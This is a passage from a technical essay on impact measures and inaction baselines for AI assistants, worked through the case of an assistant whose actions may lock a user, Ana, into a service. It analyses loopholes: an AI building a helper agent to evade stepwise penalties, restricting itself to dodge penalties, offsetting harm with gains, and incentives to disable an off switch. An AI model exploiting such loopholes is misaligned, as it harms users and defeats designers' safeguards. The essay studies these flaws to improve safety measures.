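This requires the designer to describe the finished task as a condition that someone can check at any later time. The designer must also keep rewarding the AI for as long as the comparison continues, at a rate that depends on β. Booking a flight or answering a question leaves no obvious lasting state to reward.

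Later consequences are even harder to handle. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, observed that they are often the whole point of a task, since people want a cure for cancer so that patients will live longer and do things with their lives. Krakovna agreed that it is difficult to specify all these effects and to separate them from side effects that the AI should clean up, such as the pollution from a new nuclear power plant. Ana's permit might allow her to open a shop, which might give her further options. A reward for holding the permit protects the permit, but under an absolute difference the assistant would still score higher if the shop failed.

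Krakovna also mentioned restarting the comparison whenever the AI completes its task, though she called this a bit hacky. A new copy made at t = 1 would include the permit, so the assistant would have no reason to surrender it. But if the assistant had already enrolled Ana in the service, the new copy would also include the coming lock, and the assistant would lose its reason to cancel.

### A surplus the assistant can spend

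Scoring only losses leaves a different problem, which follows from the definitions. The permit gives Ana one more bit than she has in the copy. Suppose the assistant has also enrolled her in the service and never cancels. At t = 4 the lock halves her 16 outcomes to 8, or 3 bits. She also has 3 bits in the copy, so the score shows no loss. If cancelling takes any effort, or if leaving the service in place is worth anything to the assistant, it will leave Ana locked in.

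One could reply that the constraint only requires that she be no worse off than with an idle assistant, but then the most helpful assistants are the least constrained. A surplus of s bits lets the assistant remove all but one in every 2^s of a person's outcomes. An assistant that has raised someone from 16 outcomes to 1,024 has a surplus of 6 bits, so it can remove 63 out of every 64 without breaking the constraint.

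Using an absolute difference does not solve the problem. The lock closes the gap that the permit opened, so leaving the lock in place would reduce the assistant's penalty by 5 units at every step from t = 4.

Worse, the assistant can create a surplus by overruling Ana. Suppose there is no permit, and the assistant enrols her, blocks her from giving up the lease and never cancels. She has 4 bits until the lock takes effect and 3 bits afterwards, which matches the copy. Without the block, the lock would have counted as a loss of one bit. The assistant again gains by blocking her, because the options she meant to give up offset the ones it takes. Proposition 2 does not rule this out, because the assistant interferes to gain from the service, and the proposition sets all such gains to zero.

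Relative reachability avoids the problem by comparing outcomes one at a time. For Ana, this means checking whether she could bring about each outcome in the copy and whether she still can in the actual world. In the permit case, she can bring about 8 outcomes in the copy at t = 4. Just before the lock, she can bring about those 8 and another 8 that the permit added. Her total depends on how many of these the lock removes, not which ones.

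| What the lock removes | Ana's total afterwards | Loss in total bits | Outcomes lost, counted singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 that the permit added | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| 4 of each kind | 3 bits | 0 bits | 4 |
| The 8 she would have had anyway | 3 bits | 0 bits | 8 |

In the last row, Ana has lost everything she could have done with an idle assistant, yet a score based on her total shows no loss. Like relative reachability, the future-task method gives no credit for an outcome that is out of reach in the copy, so the assistant can't offset the options it locks with those it saves by blocking Ana.

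Measuring goal-based power instead of channel capacity would not help. Heitzig and Potham require a person's power to depend only on how attainable her goals are, not on what those goals are. They call this condition neutrality. Their measure, like empowerment, can therefore stay the same when one set of options replaces another.

Counting each outcome separately has drawbacks too. If the assistant finds Ana a better flat and she gives up the old one, everything that depended on the old flat counts as lost, regardless of what she has gained. The assistant would then have a reason to undo the move after collecting its reward, so the designer again needs a reward that lasts as long as the result. Outcomes also differ in importance. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from human feedback, but the rule would then depend on knowing what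 people value, and it was meant to avoid that.

### The copy drifts away

Even a tiny difference between two worlds grows. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The world with the AI has a different government from the world without it. Armstrong and Levinstein still want to call the AI's impact low, because many other small things could have swung the election.

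A rough calculation shows what drift could do to a comparison of Ana's levels. Suppose that unrelated events move her level up or down by about 0.1 bits a month, independently in each world. After m months the typical gap between the worlds is

0.1 × √(2m) bits,

which reaches 1 bit after 50 months. By then chance alone produces gaps as large as the lock. The gaps average out to zero, but a decrease-only score does not, because it keeps the losses and discards the gains. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the score after 50 months shows an average loss of about 0.4 bits even for an assistant that has done nothing.

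Armstrong and Levinstein address this by comparing what someone could predict in advance. They describe each world by a very large number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and group together worlds that agree on all of them. The AI's impact is how much it changes the probabilities of these groups. Nobody could have predicted which way the apricots would tip the election, so they hardly affect the probabilities. For Ana, the equivalent is to compare her expected level with and without the assistant. Purely random drift then cancels out, but a lock that the assistant can foresee still counts.

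Drift is a greater problem for an evaluator who lists individual outcomes than for one who totals them in bits. After ten years, Ana and her counterpart in the copy might have equally many options but live in different cities, with few options in common. Comparing lists, which detects hidden swaps, would then show a large loss even though the totals were equal.

### A penalty that depends on the clock

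Under this baseline, the penalty depends on the time as well as the current state of the world. If Ana has 3 bits at t = 1, she is one bit below the copy, but if she has 3 bits at t = 2, there is no gap. Standard reinforcement learning methods, which train an AI by reward, assume that the reward depends on the current state and action, not on how long the AI has been running.

One way around this is to treat the copy as part of the state. The future-task algorithm does this by updating the reference state alongside the actual one and calculating the reward from both. The AI must then keep updating the reference state for as long as it operates.

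Krakovna has suggested two other remedies. The first is to draw one state at random from the copy's course and use it as the reference for the whole run. The reference then no longer changes over time, but interference can return. If the draw for Ana falls on t = 0 or t = 1, the reference is 4 bits, and the assistant again has a reason to save her lease. The chance of this is two in five over the five moments in the example, and would be one in fifty over a hundred moments if nothing else in the copy changed.

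Her second remedy is to make a single comparison at the start, between everything the AI plans to do and doing nothing throughout. For a plan π, with E_π(t) for the level Ana would have under it, the penalty could be

sum over all steps t of max(B(t) − E_π(t), 0).

Enrolling Ana and leaving her enrolled scores 1 bit up to t = 4, while enrolling her and then cancelling scores 0. The assistant gets credit for the cancellation because it is part of the plan. But the assistant needs a model of how the world would respond to everything it might do, while forecasting inaction only requires predicting the results of no-ops. And because the assistant is penalized only at the start, it isn't penalized again if the cancellation later fails.

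*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also compares whole courses of events, but does so to judge whether deploying an AI does harm. It models the world without the AI using a separate set of transition probabilities, then compares the expected total value, from deployment onwards, with and without the AI. The AI's performance is detrimental if the total is lower with the AI than without it.

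Adding up Ana's levels in this way would let the assistant offset a loss at one time with a surplus at another. Suppose it obtains the permit and enrols her in two services, each of which halves her options at t = 4. From t = 1 to t = 4 she has 5, 4, 4 and 2 bits, a total of 15, compared with 4, 3, 3 and 3 bits in the copy, a total of 13. The plan looks better than inaction, although it leaves her with 4 outcomes instead of 8 at t = 4. The formula above counts the missing bit because it takes the loss at each step before adding.

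## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment

With the initial inaction baseline, a single copy of the world has to serve for as long as the assistant runs. The stepwise inaction baseline uses a fresh copy for every action:

1. Copy the world, in a model, just before the assistant acts.
2. Let the assistant act in the actual world and take a no-op in the copy.
3. Compare Ana's levels straight afterwards and throw the copy away.

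Write E(t) for Ana's actual level after the action at step t, and N(t) for her level in that step's copy. With a decrease-only difference, the action costs

max(N(t) − E(t), 0) bits.

As before, β sets how heavily a penalty weighs this cost. In a constraint, ε now limits the cost of each action.

Turner prefers this baseline because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes doing nothing. The first property protects the results of the assistant's task. In the earlier example, the permit doubles Ana's options, the penalty uses an absolute difference with β = 5, and there is a single reward of 30 units. Under the initial inaction baseline, the assistant's best plan was to collect the reward and then surrender the permit. Here, the assistant is penalized 5 units for obtaining the permit at t = 1, and every later copy already contains it. The assistant ends with 25 units if it keeps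 the permit and 20 if it surrenders it, so it has no reason to offset.

The assistant also cannot use the permit to offset later harm, as it could under the initial inaction baseline. Every later baseline includes the extra options from the permit, so removing them counts as a loss. A gain can offset a loss only if the same action causes both.

The second property removes the assistant's incentive to interfere. As with the initial inaction baseline, Ana gives up her lease in both worlds, so the assistant gains nothing by blocking her. The assistant can also satisfy the constraint at every step, even for a man whose health is failing, because a no-op always satisfies it. Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as having the same effect as switching the AI off for one step, so the rule gives the AI no reason to resist being switched off.

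Researchers still choose the baseline for these reasons. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, penalize an agent when an action leaves it less able to pursue randomly generated goals than a no-op would. But because doing nothing is never penalized, the penalty never rewards a rescue. In their test world, based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a vat to save a child, an agent with only this penalty almost never freed the person inside. They therefore added a term that rewards actions that leave the other person better off than a no-op would. A rule against disempowerment has the same limit, since it lets the assistant leave Ana's options locked if someone else locked them.

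### A lock that costs nothing

In its simplest form, the stepwise comparison does not detect the delayed lock. When the assistant enrols Ana at t = 1, she has 4 bits in both worlds. If it lets the cancellation deadline pass at t = 3, she has 3 bits in both. By t = 4 the copy also contains the enrolment, so the lock takes effect in both worlds and she has 2 bits in each. The assistant is not penalised at any step, although Ana ends up 1 bit worse off than she would have been with an idle assistant.

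A measure that looks ahead does not necessarily solve this. In Turner's small world, the AI has two steps to disable the off switch. The measure is the reward the AI could collect if it earned 1 unit for every step it stayed on. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ). Waiting one step is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the AI could still disable the switch on the second step. The difference is only 1. Compared with actually shutting down, disabling the switch would count as a change of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with Turner's discount of γ = 0.996.

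The same could happen with Ana's empowerment. If she could cancel the service herself before t = 3, her best plan would include doing so, and a measure based on that plan would show little loss. But she might still lose the options because nobody had told her about the enrolment. Tong and colleagues compare one step at a time, so their penalty could make the same error.

### Adding inaction rollouts

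The standard repair is to compare inaction rollouts from the two worlds. Krakovna and colleagues summarise each future as a discounted average. Applied to Ana, it is

rollout value = (1 − γ) × sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^k × her level k steps later,

and the cost of an action is

max(rollout value after a no-op − rollout value after the action, 0).

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so a permanent one-bit loss that begins immediately counts as exactly one bit.

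If the assistant enrols Ana at t = 1 and then does nothing, her levels from that moment are 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and so on. If it does nothing from t = 1, they are 4, 3, 3, 3, 3. The futures differ by one bit from the third step onwards, so enrolling her costs

(1 − γ) × (γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + …) = γ³ bits.

That is 0.97 bits with γ = 0.99 and 0.73 bits with γ = 0.9. If the lock took forty steps to appear, the value would be 0.67 bits with γ = 0.99 and under 0.02 bits with γ = 0.9. A designer who cares about slow harm therefore needs γ very close to 1, and the figures below use γ = 1.

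Turner used a simpler version that compares the two futures at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this misses anything that happens after that step, just as a two-step horizon missed Ana's lock.

In a discounted average, an early gain can hide a later loss. Suppose an action gives Ana two extra bits of empowerment for four steps and leaves her one bit short at every step after that. With γ = 0.9, the gain adds 0.69 bits to the average and the loss subtracts 0.66, so the evaluator records no loss. If it instead counts gains as zero at each step before averaging, it records a loss of 0.66 bits.

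Forecasts also bring back the problem of drift, because random events can make the two futures differ. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, train a model on pairs of simulated futures that share the same random events and the same later actions. Part of Ana's later level, C, is unaffected by the assistant's action. Subtracting one future's level from the other removes C exactly if it is the same in both, but leaves noise with a variance of 2 × Var(C) if each future has its own random events. Sharing events requires a simulator that can replay them.

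Chen and colleagues measure each action against the average of all available actions instead of a no-op. These scores rank the actions in the same order, but they can't be compared directly with a limit on losses. Suppose that at t = 1 the assistant can do nothing, enrol Ana or do something drastic, eventually leaving her with 3, 2 or 0 bits, respectively. The average is 1.67 bits, so enrolling her looks like a gain of 0.33 bits, but only because a much worse action was available. Doing nothing scores a gain of 1.33 bits, and subtracting that from enrolment's 0.33 gives the loss of 1 bit relative to doing nothing.

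### No credit for cancelling

With rollouts, enrolling Ana counts as a loss of 1 bit at t = 1, whatever the assistant does later. The table shows the total loss over all steps.

| What the assistant does | Without rollouts, losses only | With rollouts, losses only | With rollouts, gains and losses | Ana's loss at t = 4 compared with an idle assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
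| Enrols Ana | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Enrols Ana, then cancels | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Enrols Ana, blocks her, then cancels | 0 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0 bits |

At t = 3, the lock is already part of the default. Cancelling leaves Ana better off than a no-op would, but a decrease-only difference doesn't reward that, so the assistant will let the deadline pass if cancelling takes any effort. An absolute difference is worse because it penalizes the assistant for the bit that cancelling saves.

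A hard constraint fails differently. With ε = 0.5, it forbids enrolling Ana even if the assistant would certainly cancel, so the assistant can't do its task. With ε = 1, it allows the enrolment but then also allows the lock.

Krakovna illustrates the problem with two tasks. One is the shopping trip that leaves the robot with no reason to shut the front door. In the other, an AI earns a reward for driving along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. The AI has to accelerate, and the car then keeps its speed by default. The rollout penalizes the AI for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so driving on incurs no penalty and braking may incur one. The initial inaction baseline compares this with a world where the car never left and the pedestrian is unhurt, which gives the AI a reason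 to stop.

Letting the assistant make changes it can easily reverse would not solve the problem. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing the actions of AI agents much as an insurer would. An action counts as having side effects if it changes something specified in the contract, such as a ledger or a legal commitment, compared with an agreed no-op. The agent must also be unable to undo the change freely, instantly and on its own, within agreed limits of time and cost. If the assistant can cancel at will, enrolling Ana falls outside this definition. Letting the deadline pass also falls outside it, because that is a no-op, so the lock is never priced.

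The difficulty comes from a tradeoff Krakovna identified. If the baseline includes the AI's earlier actions, the AI has no reason to undo the harmful ones, but if the baseline leaves those actions out, the AI also has a reason to undo the useful ones.

Krakovna's compromise is the restarted inaction baseline, which begins again whenever the AI earns a reward for its task. She adds rollouts at each restart and at the end to catch delayed effects.

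For Ana's assistant, the penalty depends on whether the reward comes before or after it cancels the service, which it needs until t = 3. If it receives the reward before cancelling, the rollout at the restart gives it a penalty of 1 bit, and cancelling afterwards earns no credit. If the designer withholds the reward until the assistant cancels the service, the assistant receives no penalty and has a reason to cancel. The method also depends on rewards being rare. If the assistant earns a small reward for progress at every step, the comparison restarts at every step, and the method becomes the stepwise baseline again.

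### Small losses and withdrawn help

As with the previous-level baseline, the tolerance renews at every step. Suppose ε is 0.05 bits and the assistant takes sixty actions that each reduce Ana's empowerment by that amount, for instance by making some of her options slightly less reliable. Each action removes about 3 per cent of what she can do, which is within the constraint. Together they take her from 4 bits to 1, or from 16 outcomes to 2. If the total loss over T steps must not exceed L bits, the tolerance can be at most L/T, which is tiny for a system that acts thousands of times a day.

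A penalty does not have this gap, because with β = 5, sixty losses of 0.05 bits add up to the same 15-unit penalty as one loss of 3 bits. A constraint can nearly close the gap by limiting the running total of losses instead of each loss. But if gains reduce the total, the assistant can again offset harm with help. If they don't, an assistant that does much useful work with small temporary losses will eventually have to stop.

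Counting inaction as zero loss causes another problem when a person comes to rely on the AI. Ignoring the lease, suppose the assistant's help raises Ana from 4 bits to 5 on every day it works, but each day of help also erodes her own skills, reducing what she can do alone by 1/365 of a bit. After a year she still has 5 bits with help but only 3 without it. If the assistant then stops helping, she loses three-quarters of her options, but the measured loss is zero because stopping is the no-op.

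The earlier days of help probably incur no penalty either. With γ = 0.99 and one step per day, a day's gain of at least 1 bit adds at least 0.01 bits to the discounted average, which outweighs a lasting loss of less than 0.003 bits. Even if the evaluator counts losses separately from gains, a loss that small is well within any practical tolerance. The initial inaction baseline would show the damage as soon as the help ended, because Ana would have 3 bits, compared with 4 in the copy.

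Making withdrawal costly would protect Ana, but it would bring back the assistant's reason to resist being switched off.

### Handing the work to a helper

Stuart Armstrong found a more general weakness. Armstrong, in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, considers an AI that builds a second agent and then does nothing for ever. Write s for the actual state after a step, s′ for the state that would have followed a no-op, and D(s; s′) for any measure of how far apart they are. If the AI takes the no-op and the world has no chance events, then

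s = s′, so D(s; s′) = D(s; s) = 0.

The penalty is zero from then on, whatever the second agent does. The proof does not depend on what D measures, so it applies even to measures unrelated to the acting AI's own abilities, such as the long list of facts that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed for comparing worlds. Such measures still work with the initial inaction baseline, because the comparison state is fixed and a change counts no matter which agent makes it.

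Ana's empowerment is a measure of this kind, so the argument applies to it. In the running example, the service acts as a simple helper and locks Ana's options while the assistant does nothing.

Krakovna replied that without rollouts the stepwise baseline misses all delayed effects, with or without a helper. With rollouts, the AI's choice to build the helper is evaluated by comparing "build, then do nothing" with "do nothing throughout", and the first future includes everything the helper does. If the penalty measures the AI's own abilities, the helper's actions may not change them, so Krakovna suggested adding goals that those actions would affect. Measuring Ana's empowerment requires no added goals, because the measure falls whether the AI or the helper reduces her empowerment.

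The helper can't easily evade this rollout. To behave well in the forecast and badly in reality, it would have to tell them apart, but the assistant does nothing in both. If the helper waits for a signal from the assistant, the forecast made when the helper is built shows no harm, but the forecast made when the signal is sent does, so the penalty applies to sending the signal. The collapse is therefore complete only for the one-step comparison. With accurate rollouts that look far enough ahead, the assistant is penalized once for the helper's effects.

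Armstrong answered that a single penalty may not be enough, because building a helper could be penalised less than almost any other useful action. In Ana's case, an assistant that enrols her itself is penalised 1 bit, even if it means to cancel. If it instead builds a helper that will enrol her and then cancel, it incurs no penalty, because Ana has the same levels with the helper as without it. A constraint that forbids the assistant to enrol her would therefore still allow it to build a helper that does so.

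Krakovna accepted that building a helper in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that starts at that moment. This is harmless here because the helper cancels, but the surplus problem also returns. If the helper obtains the permit for Ana and also leaves her locked in, her total empowerment is never lower than it would have been without the helper, so the assistant receives no penalty for the lock. If the assistant had taken the same two actions itself, one after the other, it would have been penalized one bit for the lock.

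The single penalty also depends on a single forecast. If the helper later does something that nobody predicted, the stepwise baseline counts it as part of the default, so no later penalty corrects the mistake.

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) shows in a grid world how a robot could build a helper without ever incurring a penalty. The robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button, but its penalty depends on how quickly it could itself reach a red one. It assembles a second robot without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act freely, attaches the legs, and then stands still permanently. The penalty stays at zero because building the second robot doesn't change how quickly the first could reach the red button.

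His results for the two inaction baselines differ with the measure.

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise inaction | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Something other than the AI's own abilities | A helper defeats it | It holds |
| Losses in the AI's own abilities | A helper defeats it | It holds |
| Gains in the AI's own abilities | A helper defeats it | A helper mostly defeats it |

The last two rows differ because an AI and its helper can together do at least as much as the AI alone. If the AI keeps its own abilities, the pair has them too, but limiting the AI's gains does not limit the helper's. A rule against reducing Ana's empowerment belongs in the first row, which favours the initial inaction baseline. The stepwise column describes the one-step comparison. If a measure uses no-op rollouts, the initial inaction column applies to it from the moment the AI builds the helper.

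In the comments, one reader argued that the loophole exists because the penalty cannot distinguish helpers from people. The reader asked who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, and concluded that robust measures would need to model the world in much more detail. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a red herring and pointing to evidence that simple measures already work in complex environments. For Ana, a rollout gives a rough answer, which is that the assistant is responsible for every loss that would not have occurred if it had never built the helper.

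### An AI that ties its own hands

An AI can sometimes do without a helper and escape the penalty by restricting itself. Armstrong gives an example of dynamic inconsistency, which means that an agent's preferences now conflict with those it will have later. A robot stands seven steps from a red button. It can reach a blue button in eight steps by a route that passes within three steps of the red one, or in 46 steps by a detour. Reaching the blue button is worth r. Moving from n steps to m steps away from the red button costs

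p × |γⁿ − γᵐ|,

because the move changes how soon the robot could press it.

With γ = 0.8, r = 2p and no discount on the penalties, the short route earns a reward worth 0.34p but incurs penalties of 0.60p. The detour is even worse, so the robot does best to stay where it is. Suppose, however, that the robot can disable its ability to move south, towards the red button, for the next 31 turns. This incurs a single penalty of 0.21p, and the robot loses no reward because it has no reason to press the red button. It can then take the short route without further penalty and come out 0.13p ahead.

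The trick works with the starting-state, initial inaction and stepwise inaction baselines. With the first two, the robot would restrict itself so that it always stayed seven steps from the red button. Armstrong concluded that the problem came from measuring what the AI could achieve by its own best actions, not from restarting the comparison at every step. Turner agreed that the problem was central and affected the other baselines. He added that such restrictions can be useful, for instance when they lead an AI to gain power only in a narrow form.

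Ana's empowerment depends on her best actions, not the assistant's, so the assistant can't usually reduce its penalty this way, except when an outcome needs its cooperation. In Armstrong's most extreme example, a helper keeps its builder in a box and promises to obey orders that the builder will never give. An assistant could promise to carry out eight commands that Ana has never heard of. A measure of capacity would count the results of those commands among her options, which could hide the loss caused by the lock. Heitzig and Potham base their measure on a model of the person that can include what she knows about the AI's actions, so it doesn't have to count commands she would never think to give.

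Committing itself in advance can also be the right thing for the assistant to do. If it can set an automatic cancellation in the same action that enrols Ana, the service ends on time even if the assistant never acts again. The no-op rollout then contains no lock, so enrolling her incurs no penalty, and even a strict constraint lets the assistant finish its task. Running the forecast with the assistant's real plan instead of no-ops wouldn't give it credit for planning to cancel. Doing nothing at t = 3 still carries no penalty, so the assistant has no reason to carry out the plan, and an accurate forecast at t = 1 would predict that it won't.

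## Deciding what counts as the AI doing nothing or being absent

Both inaction baselines assume that the AI is idle in the comparison world. This works for Ana because her assistant can clearly do nothing, which means filling in no forms and sending no messages. Other systems have no action that counts as doing nothing, or have several that could. The designer then has to choose a reference policy, and that choice can change whether a given action counts as reducing human empowerment.

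*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It could alert its driver, Bob, but an alert would allow him 10 seconds to react, and the cars will collide within 8. It steers into the safety fence instead, injuring him. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured both drivers much more severely, so the car left Bob better off than a no-op would have. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming traffic and back again, unhurt. If he is right, the car harmed him compared with one that handed him control, so whether it harmed him depends on the baseline.

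### When a no-op is dangerous or undefined

A no-op works as the baseline when stopping leaves things as they are, as when a cleaning robot stops cleaning. But Lindner and colleagues point out that for a car on a highway, doing nothing probably ends in a crash. Naiff and Goel extend the objection to every task that needs a sequence of actions and causes harm if the AI stops partway through. The stepwise baseline is the most vulnerable to this objection, because it compares the AI's action with a no-op at every step. The initial inaction baseline can also fail if the AI takes over from a human driver at speed and the comparison world starts with a moving car.

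If the no-op is dangerous, the constraint rules out nothing. Suppose a passenger has 4 bits of empowerment now and would have none after the crash that the no-op leads to. The constraint then requires only that E ≥ 0, which every action satisfies. The car could lock its doors and take her somewhere she never asked to go without violating it, and a decrease-only penalty would also be zero.

Often it isn't clear which action is the no-op. For a car, doing nothing might mean sending no signal to the motor and steering, or repeating the last command. In a bend, the first may let the wheels straighten while the second keeps them turned. For a system that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string. But its effect depends on the surrounding software, which might show a blank reply, ask again until it gets an answer, or submit a form that was already filled in. The same problem could arise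 with Ana's assistant. If the service enrols everyone whose assistant hasn't objected by t = 1, an idle assistant leaves her enrolled with 2 bits at t = 4, so the lock no longer counts as a loss.

The forecast that follows an action also needs a reference policy. Lindner and colleagues observe that if the AI is judged by an inaction rollout, which assumes it does nothing after the action, it can jump but cannot plan its landing. They suggest the forecast might follow the AI's current policy instead.

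### Handing over, or falling back on a safe default

One alternative to the no-op is to hand each decision to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal of this kind by Vanessa Kosoy, for AIs that can delegate at every step. The baseline is the expected performance of an AI that always delegates. For Ana, this means asking what she would have done with the assistant's controls. The moving car now has a driver, and the baseline reflects what Ana can do rather than what happens when nobody acts. But the comparison assumes that she is present, attentive and fast enough. Bob had 8 seconds, though the procedure allowed him 10, and nobody could keep up with a system that delegates thousands of decisions a day.

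Experts can also write a default policy for a particular kind of work. Beckers and colleagues describe a standard under which a self-driving car alerts its driver and, if the driver does not react within 10 seconds, flashes its emergency lights, slows down and eventually stops. This is a far better way to define a car doing nothing than a car with no one steering. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing such a policy takes time and is not always feasible, and they consider safe baselines for continuous control an unsolved problem.

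Medicine has long used different defaults for different questions. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) point out that one would judge a drug's harm against a placebo, but a negligent doctor's harm against standard clinical practice. They define harm as how much better off the person would have been under the default, counting only losses and averaging over what might have happened.

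In their example, a disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent alive. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10 per cent, because half of the people it kills would have lived. Now let treatment 1 be the default. If treatment 2 kills patients at random, it harms

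0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of them,

since 80 per cent of those it kills would have survived under treatment 1. The better default gives a stricter standard. A comparison of average survival would have shown no difference between the treatments at all, and a comparison of Ana's expected bits can hide losses in the same way.

### A random assistant as the reference

A designer who knows nothing about the domain can still let the AI in the comparison world act at random. Yang and colleagues did this in their study of how assistants affect a second person, the bystander. They take the bystander's effective empowerment at every step, given the assistant's policy π, and add it up:

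J(π) = expected sum over steps t of γ^t × the bystander's effective empowerment at step t

Bystander disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

If the difference is positive, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander relative to the reference. This measure compares whole policies, not single actions. The user and the bystander follow the same fixed rules in both worlds, so any difference comes from the assistant.

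Each world is a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander walk towards goals, and whenever one of them arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant can help the user by moving boxes out of the way. Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability and looked three steps ahead when measuring empowerment. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective took account of the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points.

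| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference when the assistant had to stand beside a box to move it, but it made a large difference when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant already models the bystander as moving at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it has less reason to interfere.

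They also tried a remedy that needs no baseline: training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 further layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

How informative the rates are depends on the random reference. The analysis in the next four paragraphs is based on the published set-up but goes beyond Yang and colleagues' conclusions.

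The definition counts any positive difference, however small. If the rates were calculated the same way, an assistant that affected the bystander no differently from a random one would still do worse than it in about half of the layouts by chance. The five rates between 43 and 61 per cent are therefore weak evidence that training made things worse, while the 96 per cent rate is strong evidence.

In one layout the bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant leaves the box there because the user's goal never appears in that corner. Yang and colleagues call this disempowerment by omission. It counts as disempowerment because the baseline is a random assistant that can move any box and will sometimes move the right one. If it had a one-in-twenty chance of doing so at each step, it would free the bystander in about 92 per cent of 50-step episodes. An idle assistant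 would never move the box, so a comparison with it would probably show no loss. Using the random baseline therefore means counting a failure to rescue the bystander as disempowerment, which the designer may or may not have wanted.

Freezing has the opposite effect. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so. If it did this at one step in ten, and each freeze lasted three steps, the bystander would be unable to move about 27 per cent of the time. This lowers the bystander's empowerment in the reference case, so a trained assistant that rarely freezes anyone looks better. It may partly explain why the empowerment-maximising assistant had its lowest rate, 27 per cent, in this condition, although the drop from 31 per cent is within the margin of error. The goal-inferring assistant reached 96 per cent even with this lower reference, so it would probably still be found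 to disempower the bystander if the reference were an idle assistant.

The published procedure for estimating the bystander's empowerment also doesn't match the definition. The definition makes empowerment depend on how the trained assistant would act over the next three steps. The procedure tries each of the bystander's possible first actions while moving every other agent at random, then moves everyone at random for the remaining steps. The trained assistant affects the result only through the positions it has already brought about, so an assistant that was prepared to block the bystander in every direction would seem harmless until it had done so.

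*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives a more general reason not to use random action as the baseline. In most worlds, random actions achieve little and are slightly worse than having no AI. In a world where a single action can do great damage, a random AI may cause a disaster. Almost any AI would then meet the standard, even though this is where people most need a high one.

### A world without the AI

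The absence baseline removes the AI from the comparison world, and people there know that it is absent. Armstrong and Levinstein came close to this with a physical device. The signal that switches on their AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. They call the signal's arrival X and measure the AI's impact as the difference between the world given X and the world given not-X. The designers can make not-X as rare as they like, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is.

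The gas matters because its failures aren't correlated with anything else important. If power cuts were what usually kept Ana's assistant off, most worlds without the assistant would also be worlds with power cuts. Ana can do less during a power cut, so the standard would drop for a reason unrelated to the assistant.

A failed start still differs from absence, because the people in the not-X world have built an AI and expect it to run. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that these people will probably just try again. They also recommend sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is on. Its existence then has no visible effects apart from those of its decisions, so there is little difference between an idle AI and a missing one. This could be done with a machine in a laboratory, but not with an assistant that Ana talks to every day.

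*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* separates the two cases by giving the world without the AI its own transition probabilities. The paper calls the expected total value in that world the baseline value. In its example, the state of the world is a square on a 48 by 48 grid, and people want it to be near one particular square. Without an AI, they move it a step closer with probability 0.8 at each time step. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from how good the starting state is and 3.7 from the improvements people make afterwards.

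In this grid, the AI can choose to stay put. An AI that always did so would keep the world at its starting square and earn only 4.1. An AI that earned 6 would look helpful compared with this idle AI, but its performance would be detrimental by the paper's definition. The gap is artificially wide because people in this grid stop steering once the AI takes over. However, people who rely on an AI may well stop doing things for themselves too.

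Turner's notion of non-obstruction, from 2020, applies the same comparison to what people can achieve. Take a set of goals that a person might have. For each goal P, let V(P; on) be how well she could expect to do if she pursued P with the AI switched on, and V(P; off) how well she could expect to do with it off. The AI is non-obstructive if

V(P; on) ≥ V(P; off) for every goal P in the set.

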